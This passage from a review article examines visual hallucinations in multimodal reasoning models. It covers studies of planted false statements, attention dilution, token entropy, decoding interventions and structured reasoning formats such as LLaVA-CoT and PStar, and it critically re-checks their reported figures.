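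However, the copies trained on corrections did better than the comparison copies partly because they finished more of their answers. The copies trained on true sentences often ran into the token limit. For MiMo-VL-7B, this happened in 230 of 750 answers, compared with 96 for the copy trained on corrections. Among MiMo-VL-7B's finished answers to all the questions with a plain false sentence, 89% were right after training on corrections and 75% after training on true sentences. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 84% and 72%. The benefit is still clear, but it is only a little more than half of the gap when unfinished answers count as failures.

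### From the chain to the answer

A false statement in the chain matters less if the model can still answer correctly. In the planted-sentence experiment, Lyu and colleagues found 2,914 chains that explicitly settled on the wrong answer implied by the false sentence. The final answer was still right in 742 of these, about a quarter, typically because the model restarted the task after the chain and answered from the image. Only 22 chains that settled on the right answer were followed by the implied wrong one. These counts miss many cases because two-thirds of all chains never explicitly stated an answer.

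Mistakes that models make on their own show a similar pattern. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang and colleagues had two reasoning models, MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision, describe photographs, then used CHAIR to check the reasoning chain and the final description separately for invented objects. The description usually contained an invented object when the chain did, and almost never when the chain had none.

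The researchers only compared chains that happened to be clean with chains that were not, although the paper presents this as a causal analysis. A simple photograph makes both a clean chain and a clean description more likely, so the two would be correlated even if the chain had no influence on the description. In a description task, the final text may also largely repeat the chain. The experiment with planted sentences provides better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided which chains received a false sentence.

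Fang and colleagues also tried to improve answers by improving chains. They trained five reasoning models to prefer corrected chains and answers to faulty ones. For one of them, Orsta-R1, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 40.7% to 35.3%. Without the part of the training that dealt with the chain alone, it fell only to 37.3%. The 2-point difference is what one would expect if better chains led to better answers, but it amounts to six of the 300 descriptions.

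### False captions that improve answers

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *HIVE* that false content sometimes helps. They had a model write several captions for each image, and a group of automatic detectors sorted these into faithful and hallucinated ones. Four vision-language models then answered questions about the image with either a faithful or a hallucinated caption added to the prompt. The table shows how many points higher or lower accuracy was with the hallucinated caption than with the faithful one.

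| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | +2.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Objects for a robot to grasp | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Skin lesions | +11.8 | +6.8 | +0.7 | +16.9 |
| Plant diseases | +14.7 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 |

The large gains are all on specialised images. In one case, a model had to decide whether a skin lesion was benign. The faithful caption mentioned the lesion's asymmetry and irregular border, and the model wrongly concluded that it was malignant. The hallucinated caption mentioned a pattern of blood vessels that was not in the image. That pattern suggested a harmless kind of growth, so the model correctly answered that the lesion was benign.

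He and colleagues argue that such captions give the model more possibilities to consider when the image is ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that some of the "hallucinations" were good guesses. The study counts speculation that can't be verified from the image as hallucination, but an unverifiable guess at the disease can still be correct. The detectors also agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of captions. The gains are measured relative to a faithful caption, so they may be partly due to a dull but accurate caption having misled the model.

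The effect also depends heavily on the settings used to generate the captions. The 14.7-point gain on plant diseases came with a temperature of 0.6 (a setting that controls how random the wording is) and a limit of 256 tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, the gain became a loss of 4.5 points, and with a limit of 128 tokens, it became a loss of 4.7 points. The results for skin lesions reversed in the same way.

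The results of *HIVE* and *Seeing Is Not Checking* are compatible, because the studies used different kinds of false content. Lyu's group chose each false sentence to lead to a particular wrong answer. The captions contained whatever errors the model made, and many of these may have been irrelevant to the question. On everyday scenes, where both studies drew on the same dataset, the hallucinated captions changed accuracy by less than 3 points. False claims seem to do more damage when the answer relies on them.

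### Planted errors and natural ones

Lyu and colleagues planted their errors because models reasoning freely do not always state the relevant fact, and when they do, its position and wording vary. Planting gives every model the same mistake in the same place. It also makes the mistakes unusual, so the 50% recovery rate does not estimate how often models correct their own errors. Nor does it measure how often models make errors.

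The planted errors concern facts that the model can read correctly from the image. Natural errors are more common where the model reads the image badly, so a second look may not help. A natural error may also follow several sentences that seem to support it, or be introduced with the words "looking at the image", which made planted errors harder to correct. These differences suggest that models correct their own errors less often than planted ones. But a model may state its own error hesitantly, or later describe the same object correctly, and either could make correction easier.

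In the training experiment, InternVL3.5-8B also answered 250 questions about everyday scenes with nothing planted in its reasoning, so any mistakes were its own. It got 68.0% right before training, 71.2% after training on true sentences and 77.6% after training on corrections. Among finished answers, however, the copy trained on true sentences scored 85.6% and the copy trained on corrections scored 83.3%. Training on corrections made the model much better at correcting planted errors, but these results provide no evidence that it became better at catching its own.

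## Measurements of attention and uncertainty inside the model

A model can make claims that contradict an image even while the image remains in its context. Researchers who have examined the internals of open models offer two main explanations. The first is that the model's own text draws attention away from the image, so errors should become more common as the chain grows. The second is that errors cluster where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, whether early or late in the chain. The measurements fit parts of both explanations, but they do not show that either mechanism causes most visual hallucinations.

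### The dilution argument

As the text grows, a fixed number of image tokens shares attention with more and more text tokens. *Look on Demand* (2026) calls this attention dilution. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens. If every token drew equal attention, the image tokens would get 85% of it alongside 100 text tokens and 22% alongside 2,000.

The argument then needs a step from less attention to more hallucination. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, split the output of an attention layer into two parts:

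$$O_i = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_{ij} V_j + \sum_{k \in \text{image}} A_{ik} V_k$$

*A*<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *V*<sub>j</sub> is the information that token *j* contributes. As the image weights shrink, the text part dominates and the model relies more on its language prior. In the baseball photograph, the words "raised bat" would then have more influence than the empty space in front of the plate.

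In practice, attention is spread very unevenly across tokens. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the token's weight grows exponentially with that score, so a score 2.3 higher gives ten times the weight. The image would get 74% of the attention alongside 2,000 text tokens if each image token had ten times the weight of a text token, but only 37% alongside 100 text tokens if each had a tenth of the weight. Token counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how much attention the image gets.

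Attention also varies among a model's heads, the units within each layer that compute attention in parallel. Yang and colleagues measured all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that a small subset accounted for most of the attention to the image. Some attention goes to text with almost no content. In *RAVE* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept attending to its default instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", while its visual attention fell.

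A smaller share of attention on the image does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information either. Once a model has written that the catcher crouches behind the batter, it can get that fact from the sentence. The vectors of text tokens can also carry details that earlier layers copied from the image, so the text part of the sum above is not purely a language prior. Losing attention on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the grass, also does no harm.

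### Attention by layer and by position

Liu and colleagues support their explanation with two comparisons. In the first, their reasoning model gave image tokens little attention across layers, and even less in the deeper ones. The non-reasoning model kept a fairly high and steady share of attention on the image from the shallow to the middle layers, concentrated on the relevant parts. In the second, they used steering to lengthen the reasoning model's chains of thought, and its attention to the image fell while its attention to the instruction rose.

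Dilution does not explain the second half of that result, because the instruction also stays the same length, so a longer chain should reduce its share of attention too. Steering can alter more than length, so it may have changed the attention directly. Liu and colleagues also treat attention to the instruction as reliance on language priors, but the instruction includes the question, which a model has to read to answer correctly.

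Fang and colleagues also found, on 300 photographs, that the reasoning models attended less to the image than Qwen2.5-VL did. They then removed the least informative 10% of tokens from the models' own reasoning chains and trained the models on the shortened chains, and hallucination fell. Dilution is an unlikely reason for this improvement. With 576 image tokens and a 50-token question, cutting a 200-token chain to 180 would raise the image's share of attention only from 70% to 71% if attention were spread equally over all tokens.

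Most later studies also find a decline in visual attention. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that visual attention is strongest in the middle layers during the first few tokens of the chain, then weakens. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin and colleagues describe long chains in which models attend heavily to their own reasoning and neglect the image. *RAVE* found the decline in two models without reasoning training, so it is not specific to reasoning models. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found a steeper drop on MathVista than on a task about differences between images. The steeper drop could reflect a problem with long reasoning, or just that algebra requires less attention to the image.

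*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that smaller models attend to the image only occasionally during the chain of thought, with a sharp peak in the answer, while larger models spread their attention to it more evenly. However, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* that R1-OneVision's answer tokens gave the image less than 4% of the attention they divided between the image and the chain.

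In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested whether models stop attending to the part of the image that matters, which an overall decline in attention does not show. They drew boxes by hand around the evidence needed to answer each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. They measured attention at seven positions, from the first token of the reasoning chain to the last token of the answer, in two Qwen3-VL reasoning models and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

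Attention to the evidence fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and by 91% for GLM on HallusionBench. In the Qwen models, though, the remaining visual attention was more concentrated on the evidence than before. The comparison is also between tokens with different roles, since the first starts the analysis and the last may only complete an answer that the chain has already reached.

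Whether the decline in visual attention did harm depended on the task. On HallusionBench, wrong answers had less visual attention than correct ones from start to finish. On MathVista, wrong answers started with more visual attention than correct ones but had less from partway through. Raghu and Pandev also tried using visual attention to catch errors. They accepted the 90% of answers that looked safest, then replaced the accepted answers that had the least visual attention. This lowered the error rate by up to 1.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level questions, but raised it by up to 1.9 points on MathVista. It made results worse in 12 of 18 tests. Low visual attention doesn't always mean an answer is wrong, because a model that has read the numbers off a diagram can finish the algebra without attending to the image again.

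In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the non-reasoning Qwen3-VL-8B write chains for 2,000 questions. When the model was right, its visual attention started high and quickly dropped to a low level. When it was wrong, its attention fell more slowly and stayed higher late in the chain, which dilution would not predict. Hard images may need more attention and still produce more errors, so this doesn't show that attention to the image is harmful. But it counts against treating low attention late in a chain as a sign of hallucination.

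The studies also differ on which layers' attention best picks out the evidence. Raghu and Pandev found these layers among the first six in the Qwen3-VL models but around layers 15 to 20 of 40 in GLM. Yang and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA-1.5 was best focused in the middle layers, then shifted back in the last layers towards areas that uninformative heads mainly attend to in the first layer. Averaging attention over all layers can therefore hide how well some of them pick out the evidence.

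### Errors at uncertain moments

The rival account starts from entropy, which measures how unsure a model is about its next token. At step *t*, the model gives each possible token *w* a probability *p*<sub>t</sub>(*w*), and the entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} p_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 0.69 when two are equally likely and 2.30 when ten are. Entropy can be high for reasons other than uncertainty about the image. For example, "However", "But" and "Still" may all fit at the start of a sentence, and the choice does not affect how the model describes the image.

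Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, studied transition words such as "however" and "therefore", using questions about everyday scenes and mathematics. They counted a token as uncertain when its entropy exceeded 1.0, a level between that of two and three equally likely choices. More than 70% of errors came right after an uncertain transition. They also report that errors were three times as likely around transition words as in ordinary description. The threefold difference is more useful than the 70% figure because, if both count the same stretches of text, about 44% of the text lay near a transition and many errors would fall there by chance.

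Qian and colleagues argue that the model fails to retrieve information from the image at these points, and that this failure occurs in layers 11 to 20. In those layers, attention to the image was weaker and more scattered for tokens that began a hallucination than for correct tokens. One example compares the correct word "Town" with the hallucinated word "Sea", given the same image and preceding text. At each layer, the researchers measured how far each word's hidden state was from the usual hidden states of correct words. The distances for the two words diverged after layer 11. However, this is a single pair, and two different words would have different hidden states even if neither were a hallucination.

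The models reconsidered on their own in only 4 of 63 cases, and when prompted to reconsider, they corrected the error in 8 of 72. Visual attention stayed low even when a model wrote "Let me check", which may help explain why models in the image-swap test missed the new picture.

Ma and colleagues instead sort the text by type of thinking. GPT-5 divided R1-OneVision's reasoning chains into "normal" steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model reasons by association, and three people checked the labels. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal steps. The way steps were labeled may account for part of this difference. "A raised bat means a pitch, so there must be a ball" looks like an association because no ball is visible. If a ball were visible, an annotator might call the same step a description.

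Deng and colleagues lined up 763 hallucinated responses at the first false token. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at that token, compared with 0.012 at random positions in 465 correct responses. But a false claim often starts at a content word such as "ball", where many words are possible, while a random position may be the second half of a word, which is usually easier to predict. A comparison with the first token of true visual claims would be fairer.

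In 270 responses that Deng and colleagues examined, false passages were concentrated in the first fifth of the text, before dilution could have gone far. But invented objects in long descriptions tend to come late. Zheng and colleagues attributed those to the pressure to keep adding something new, which neither account includes.

High entropy does not reliably indicate an error. Raghu and Pandev found that wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones in all nine combinations they tested, but Deng and colleagues found higher entropy throughout the correct responses. The difference may arise because Raghu and Pandev tested reasoning models and Deng and colleagues tested a non-reasoning one. A rule that flags high-entropy answers as likely errors could therefore work on one model and fail on another.

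### Changing how the model writes at those moments

If a model's moments of uncertainty cause hallucinations, intervening at those moments should reduce hallucinations. Several groups have tried this without further training by changing decoding, the process that turns the model's probabilities into text.

Ma and colleagues use a score called visual entropy, which is meant to show how clearly the image supports a word. They take the final hidden state of each image token and convert it into word probabilities, as if the model were about to write a word there. For a given word *y*, this yields one probability *p*<sub>i</sub>(*y*) for each of the *m* image tokens. The score is

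$$E(y) = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)\log p_i(y)}{\log m}$$

The formula does not quite match the paper's description, because the probabilities for one word need not add up to one across the image, so the score can exceed 1. Suppose an image shows a bat but no ball, and "bat" has a probability of 0.3 at 20 of the 576 image tokens and zero elsewhere, while "ball" has 0.0001 at all of them. "Bat" then scores 1.14 and "ball" 0.08, although the absent object should score higher. Dividing each word's probabilities by their sum first would fix this, giving 0.47 for "bat" and 1 for "ball". According to the paper, scores run from 0 to 1, so its code may include this step.

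When the word that the model is about to write scores above 0.5, the method multiplies the probability of every word by

$$e^{-0.75\,E(y)}$$

After the correction, "ball" goes from 50% to a score of 0.24 and "bat" from 40% to 0.28, so the model writes "bat". The table shows the effect on PixelReasoner-7B. It also covers PAI, which boosts attention, and MemVR, which feeds image information back into the model. The researchers applied both at the same high-scoring steps.

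| Change to the model | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) | MathVista accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 7.8 | 62.6 |
| Penalty at every step | 16.1 | 5.7 | 61.4 |
| Penalty at low-scoring steps only | 21.8 | 7.7 | 62.7 |
| Penalty at high-scoring steps only | 15.4 | 5.3 | 64.0 |
| PAI at high-scoring steps | 19.6 | 7.0 | 63.2 |
| MemVR at high-scoring steps | 19.1 | 6.8 | 63.4 |

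The share of false object mentions fell by about a third, so the method probably did more than shorten the descriptions. Ma and colleagues take the penalty's failure at low-scoring steps as evidence that divergent steps cause the hallucinations. But the penalty favours low-scoring words, and at those steps the model has already chosen one, so the penalty would seldom change anything. Applying the penalty at every step also reduced hallucination almost as much as targeting divergent steps. The targeting mainly protected accuracy in mathematics.

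Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Uncertainty*, keep several possible words open instead of penalising some. Normally a model picks a token and feeds its embedding back in as the next input. When entropy rises above a reference level, their method, LEAD, feeds in an average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability. If "ball" has 50%, "bat" 30% and "glove" 20%, the next input is a mixture of the three. When entropy drops, the model goes back to single tokens. At the start of each uncertain stretch, LEAD also mixes in a "visual anchor":

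$$\tilde{e} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{w} p(w)\,e(w) + \lambda\,e_{\text{vis}}$$

Here *e*(*w*) is the embedding of token *w*, *e*<sub>vis</sub> is the anchor, and λ sets its strength.

LEAD improved all five models tested. R1-OneVision's score on MMHal, which runs from 0 to 6, rose from 3.52 to 3.80. With the averaging but no anchor, it reached only 3.59, so most of the gain depended on the anchor. The anchor is the average embedding of the special tokens that mark where an image begins, continues and ends. It is the same for every image, so it adds no visual evidence, though it may prompt the model to use the image. LEAD also makes the model stop reasoning and answer after a set number of switches, so shorter chains could account for part of the improvement.

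SEED, the method Deng and colleagues propose, does add image information. Between the 5th and 60th tokens, it acts when entropy is below its average so far but has just jumped by more than 0.25. It then adds a weighted average of the image tokens' vectors to the hidden state in the first layer for two steps. SEED improved results for 21 of 27 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on POPE rose from 90.3% to 97.4% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but fell from 86.4% to 85.1% when they were objects that often appear with those in the picture. Correcting language priors should have helped most in the second case.

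Where the model attends also seems to matter less than the account implies. Deng and colleagues tested a variant that spreads attention evenly over the image instead of emphasising its prominent parts. It raised accuracy on a benchmark of multi-step questions from 78.2% to 80.2%, about the same as SEED (80.0%), though it was much slower. The similar gain suggests that the benefit did not come from directing attention to the right part of the image.

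### Whether lost attention causes the errors

Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that attention maps cannot show whether scattered attention causes hallucinations. A blurred or crowded picture could cause both. Three of the papers that link reasoning hallucinations to weak visual attention (Liu et al., Qian et al. and Xu et al.) share an author, Zhongxing Xu, so their findings are not fully independent.

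Experiments that change attention provide better evidence, and their effects are mostly modest. In the table above, PAI acted at the same steps as Ma and colleagues' penalty but reduced hallucination only about a third as much. This suggests that more attention helps somewhat, and that making unsupported words less likely helps more. The penalty could work whatever the cause of the error.

Qian and colleagues changed attention through training. Their method, V-STAR, rewards the model for attending to the image in layers 11 to 20 when entropy is high. It also trains the model to pause and reconsider. The table shows what each part added to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

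| Training | MMHal score (0–6) | RealWorldQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 68.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.81 | 69.7 |
| With the attention reward | 3.92 | 71.7 |
| With forced reflection | 3.99 | 71.6 |
| With both | 4.12 | 72.6 |

On MMHal, rewarding correct answers accounts for half of the total gain, and the attention reward alone adds a further 0.11 points. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, the attention reward adds 2 points. These results are the most direct support for the idea that attention at uncertain moments matters, although training for attention may also change other behaviour.

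Lyu and colleagues found that models adopted planted false statements while still attending to the right object, which is the hardest finding for both accounts to explain. Attending to an object and comparing it with a sentence seem to be separate steps, so a model can accept a false claim without any loss of attention to the object.

### What each account predicts for structured formats

If dilution is the main problem, the length of a format should matter more than its content. With 576 image tokens, a 50-token question and attention spread equally over all tokens, the image would receive 84% of the attention after a 60-token layout and 47% after a 600-token one. Long field names and repeated labels would do as much harm as reasoning of the same length. The poor perception scores that Liu and colleagues got with empty chains are evidence against a simple version of this idea.

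If uncertain moments are the main problem, the value of a format depends on whether it makes the model attend to the image at those moments. A full description at the start would not help with uncertainty that arises ten steps later. A fixed layout might remove some risky transitions, because the next label replaces the choice between "however" and "therefore". But certainty about a label does not make the claim after it more accurate, and the model could fill in a "check" field without attending to the image, as it can when it writes "Let me check".

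| Format | Prediction from dilution | Prediction from uncertain moments |
|---|---|---|
| Short layout with no second look | Fewer errors than a long free-form chain | Little change, unless it removes uncertain steps |
| Long layout with a full description first | More errors in the later fields | Errors wherever a later step is uncertain |
| Long layout with a look at each uncertain step | Errors still increase with length | Fewer errors, despite the length |

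The last row separates the two accounts most clearly. A fair test would give one model two formats of equal length, one with prompts to look at the image at uncertain steps and the other with the same prompts at random steps. If dilution is the cause, the two should give the same results. If models attend to the right object but do not compare it with what they have written, as in the planted-error tests, even looking at the image at uncertain steps may help little unless the format also makes the model check its claim against the image.

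## Reasoning divided into labelled stages, fields or code

The most direct test of a structured format would compare two copies of one model, one writing structured chains and the other free-form chains. Both would learn from the same questions and facts and have the same token limit. The researchers would check each chain's visual claims and report how many there were and what share was false.

Each condition rules out one alternative explanation for a good result. A model that writes in stages may do better because it learned from better examples or because it used more tokens. If a study scores only final answers, a format that helps with arithmetic looks the same as one that helps with reading the image.

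The right free-form chain for comparison depends on what researchers want to test. A layout with a "description" stage both adds a label and makes the model describe the image before it reasons. To test the labels alone, researchers would keep every sentence and delete only words such as TASK and DESCRIPTION in the baseball example. They would let the second copy reason in any order to test the whole format. None of the studies below meets all these conditions, and none compares the share of false claims in the two kinds of chain.

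### Four stages with tags

*LLaVA-CoT* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents an early model that reasons in labelled stages. The model writes a summary of the task, a caption describing the relevant parts of the image, a reasoning stage and a conclusion. A pair of tags marks the beginning and end of each stage, and the user sees only the conclusion.

To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o write staged answers to about 99,000 questions from ten existing datasets, including photographs, charts, documents and geometry problems. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct to imitate these answers, so the model learned both the layout and GPT-4o's way of solving problems. Liu and colleagues suggested that such imitation may also make reasoning rigid.

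Two comparison models help separate these influences. One was trained on the datasets' original answers, and the other on GPT-4o's staged text with the tags removed.

| Version | HallusionBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.3 | 56.6 |
| Trained on the original answers | 42.9 | 59.0 |
| Trained on staged text without tags | 45.0 | 60.9 |
| Trained on staged text with tags | 47.8 | 62.4 |

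Training on the original answers accounted for 2.6 points of the 7.5-point gain on HallusionBench, the staged text added 2.1, and the tags added 2.8. The last step comes close to testing the labels alone, because the training text was otherwise the same. The tagged model probably did not use a search over several candidate answers, which would have given it an unfair advantage. The table's caption says it did, but another table in the paper lists the same scores as results without the search.

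It is less clear that the tags improved perception. HallusionBench also tests mathematics and knowledge, so a higher score can come from better reasoning. MMStar, another of the six benchmarks, scores different skills separately. With the tags, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.8% in science and technology and from 55.2% to 58.0% in logical reasoning. Coarse perception barely changed (68.4% to 68.8%), and fine-grained perception fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Most of the benefit was probably in reasoning.

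Xu, Jin and colleagues argue that models often state a conclusion too early and then try to justify it, and that tags help a model keep track of which stage it is in. A caption written before the reasoning might stop a model from assuming that a raised bat means there is a ball. But if the caption wrongly mentions a ball, the later stages will start from that mistake.

A search method can also compare alternatives at the boundaries between stages. In the search used with LLaVA-CoT, the model writes several versions of a stage, and a separate reward model scores them and keeps the best. If every version scores too low, the model rewrites the previous stage. The search raised the MMStar score from 57.6 to 62.5 but the HallusionBench score only from 47.8 to 49.1, and it required more computation.

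### After LLaVA-CoT

Later projects still divided the reasoning but often changed how they chose the steps. *Pseudocode-Guided Structured Reasoning for Automating Reliable Inference in Vision-Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and Wang, 2026) lists MMStar scores of 59.5% for LlamaV-o1, 61.3% for Mulberry and 61.7% for AStar. These are all above LLaVA-CoT's 57.6%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 64.1% with no added structure. A newer base model can therefore matter more than the layout, so scores for systems built on different models are weak evidence of which layout is best.

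*CoTZero* (Du, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed stages with questions that break down into smaller ones. Its software turns a caption into simple facts, writes a yes/no question about each, and merges similar questions into longer ones. The training examples reverse this process, splitting a long question into its parts. False versions of the questions change a single detail, such as an object or a colour.

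Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on such questions rose from 65.3% to 81.1% after the full training, but the study did not train a copy on free-form chains about the same facts for comparison. Removing training rewards gives some idea of how much the labels contributed. One reward checks only that the tags around the reasoning and the answer are present and in order. Without it, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.8%, or from 145 to 141 correct answers out of 186. Without the reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to 64.5%.

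### Steps chosen from a library

Ni and colleagues let the sequence of steps vary with the question. Their method, PStar, has nine functions, including visual analysis, numerical analysis, regular reasoning and self-reflection. A sequence such as SA() RR() RR() looks like code, but no program runs. Each name only specifies what kind of text the model should write next, so this sequence calls for an analysis of the problem followed by two steps of regular reasoning.

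To build a library of sequences, the researchers selected 500 varied questions from three mathematics and science datasets and searched for a sequence that led to the right answer for each. The search prefers sequences with a low cost, adding an estimate of the cost still to come. The cost so far is

$$g = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i \times \text{length}_i}{\text{usefulness}_i}$$

Here λ is 1 for regular reasoning, 1.8 for reflection or looking for errors, and 1.6 for everything else. Usefulness is the share of a step's tokens that did not appear in earlier steps. The formula gives 360 (1.8 × 100 / 0.5) for a 100-token reflection in which half the tokens are new, and 100 for a regular step of the same length with only new tokens. The formula does not check the text against the image, so a step full of new but false details would get a low value.

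For a new question, PStar picks the sequence from the library question most similar in meaning and difficulty. It measures difficulty by the question's readability, vocabulary and sentence length, and by the density of edges and variety of colours in the image. These are crude measures of visual difficulty. For example, "Is there a ball in the picture?" is equally easy to read whether the ball is large and central or hidden behind a catcher's glove.

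The rise in Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 59.3% comes from a simpler experiment that used the same sequence of steps for every question. The table compares this sequence with a longer, eight-step one. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | No sequence | SA() RR() RR() | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed mathematics and science, multiple-choice | 51.0 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| Mixed mathematics and science, open-ended | 12.7 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
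| Mixed mathematics and science, yes/no | 43.1 | 35.4 | 47.5 |
| MathVerse, multiple-choice | 40.5 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

The three-step sequence gained 8.3 points on one set but lost about as much on two others. The eight-step sequence improved scores on all four sets, but it also let the model write much more. The yes/no scores are all below the 50% expected from guessing, so some answers were probably in a form that could not be scored. If so, a sequence can raise accuracy just by making the answers clearer.

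Choosing a suitable sequence seems to matter more than having one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.0% on MMStar with the full method, 64.1% without any sequence, and 55.5% with randomly chosen sequences. It scored 54.8% when sequences were chosen only by the meaning of the question, which is no better than choosing at random. The comparison did not include a free-form chain of equal length.

### PStar's hallucination scores

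Ni and colleagues report higher overall POPE scores with PStar for all three models they tested, but their precision and recall figures do not support this. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the model finds. For the base models, the overall score matches the F1 score, which combines the two, except in one case that looks like a misprint. For PStar, the overall score is always higher than the F1 score. Calculated the same way for the base models and PStar, F1 falls from 88.4 to 87.2 for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 86.0 to 85.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and stays at about 87.3 for Qwen2-VL-2B.

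Because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, precision and recall also reveal how often each model invented an object.

| Model | Absent objects reported as present (%) | Present objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.5 → 1.5 | 19.0 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.4 → 0.1 | 17.3 → 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.6 → 1.8 | 22.7 → 23.7 |

By this measure, PStar reduced hallucination, since the models said less often that absent objects were present. They also missed more objects that were there, and their accuracy hardly changed. This is consistent with PStar making the models more reluctant to say yes, but no better at telling whether an object is there.

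The HallusionBench results are harder to interpret. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 68.5% to 81.8%, but the share of images with every question right fell from 39.0% to 33.6%. On the full benchmark of 1,129 questions and 346 images, the second figure in each pair would mean about 205 wrong answers in total but about 230 images with at least one wrong answer, which is impossible. The two scores must cover different questions or use different scoring rules. The overall score rose by 2.3 points only because the share of questions answered correctly rose. The base models' scores also come from a public leaderboard, so the prompts and settings may have differed.

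One of PStar's examples shows why the reasoning chain needs checking as well as the answer. The question is whether Delaware is the northernmost of four states on a map, and the correct answer is no. Delaware is actually north of the other three, Arizona, Oklahoma and North Carolina, so the map's labels must be wrong. Yet PStar's first step includes the statement that the map "is labeled correctly with states". The final answer is still no, so the example counts as a success, and the paper presents it as evidence of resistance to hallucination.

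### Fields in a robot's reasoning

*Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) directly compares structured fields with a free-form chain in robotics. In its system, Qwen3-VL-2B writes a reasoning chain that a second network uses to move a robot arm. The chain has a task field that breaks the instruction into smaller tasks, a vision field that locates the relevant objects in the image, and a robot field that sketches a path for the gripper.

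The researchers removed each field in turn. They also used the same automatically generated labels to train a version that wrote a free-form reasoning chain. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at four simulated tasks, each named after the object the robot must move.

| Chain | Spoon | Carrot | Cube | Eggplant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 95.8 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 81.2 |
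| Without the robot field | 95.8 | 87.5 | 54.2 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Without the task field | 95.8 | 91.7 | 54.2 | 33.3 | 68.8 |
| Without the vision field | 95.8 | 79.2 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Free-form | 100.0 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 65.6 |

This study controls the training better than most because both versions learned from the same labels. But the 15.6-point difference depends heavily on one task, moving an eggplant. The percentages fit 24 attempts per task, which would mean the structured version succeeded 18 times on that task and the free-form version 5 times. On the other three tasks combined, the structured version would have succeeded in 60 of 72 attempts and the free-form version in 58. The free-form version was slightly ahead with the spoon and the carrot.

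The benefit may also be specific to robots. The network that moves the arm uses the model's hidden states for the tokens of the chain, not the finished text. A fixed layout could help the network find the target's location in those states, even if a free-form chain describes the scene just as accurately. Ling and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether the chain was true, and a robot can locate an object correctly and still drop it.

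Removing the vision field did almost as much harm as removing the whole layout, so that field's content seems important. The field contains regions and points in the image, so it provides grounding as well as a label.

### Describing the image first

A format can also specify what the model should write first. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, had models describe the image in full and then placed the description before the question. They did this because, in their tests, models answered more accurately when GPT-4 rewrote the questions to be answerable from text alone than when given the image and the original question. The models could often describe the image and had the necessary knowledge, but they failed to combine the two.

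The method also changes how the model picks each word of its answer. It first discards words with a low probability compared with the most likely one. For each remaining word *w*, it measures the distance between that word and the model's predictions at every position *j* in the text before the answer, including the description, and keeps the shortest. Since *w* is a single word, the distance simplifies to

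$$\min_j \text{KL}\big(\text{one-hot}(w)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<j})\big) = -\log \max_j\, p(w \mid x_{<j})$$

The method uses the negative of this distance as the word's new score, which makes the word's new probability proportional to the highest probability it had anywhere in the preceding text. If "bat" and "ball" are the only candidates, and their probabilities peaked at 60% and 5%, their new probabilities are 92% and 8%. But if the description falsely mentions a ball, "ball" may score as highly as "bat", and the method would reinforce the mistake.

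GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with lower scores for false statements. On MathVista, the average score rose from 1.65 to 2.19 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.97 to 3.59 for Qwen2-VL. The method beat seven other techniques for reducing hallucination on this benchmark. But these comparisons change both the prompt and the choice of words, so they do not show the effect of the description alone. Ghosh and colleagues also found that models hallucinate more when describing charts and mathematical figures than when describing photographs, so descriptions are less reliable for some of the images that need the most reasoning.

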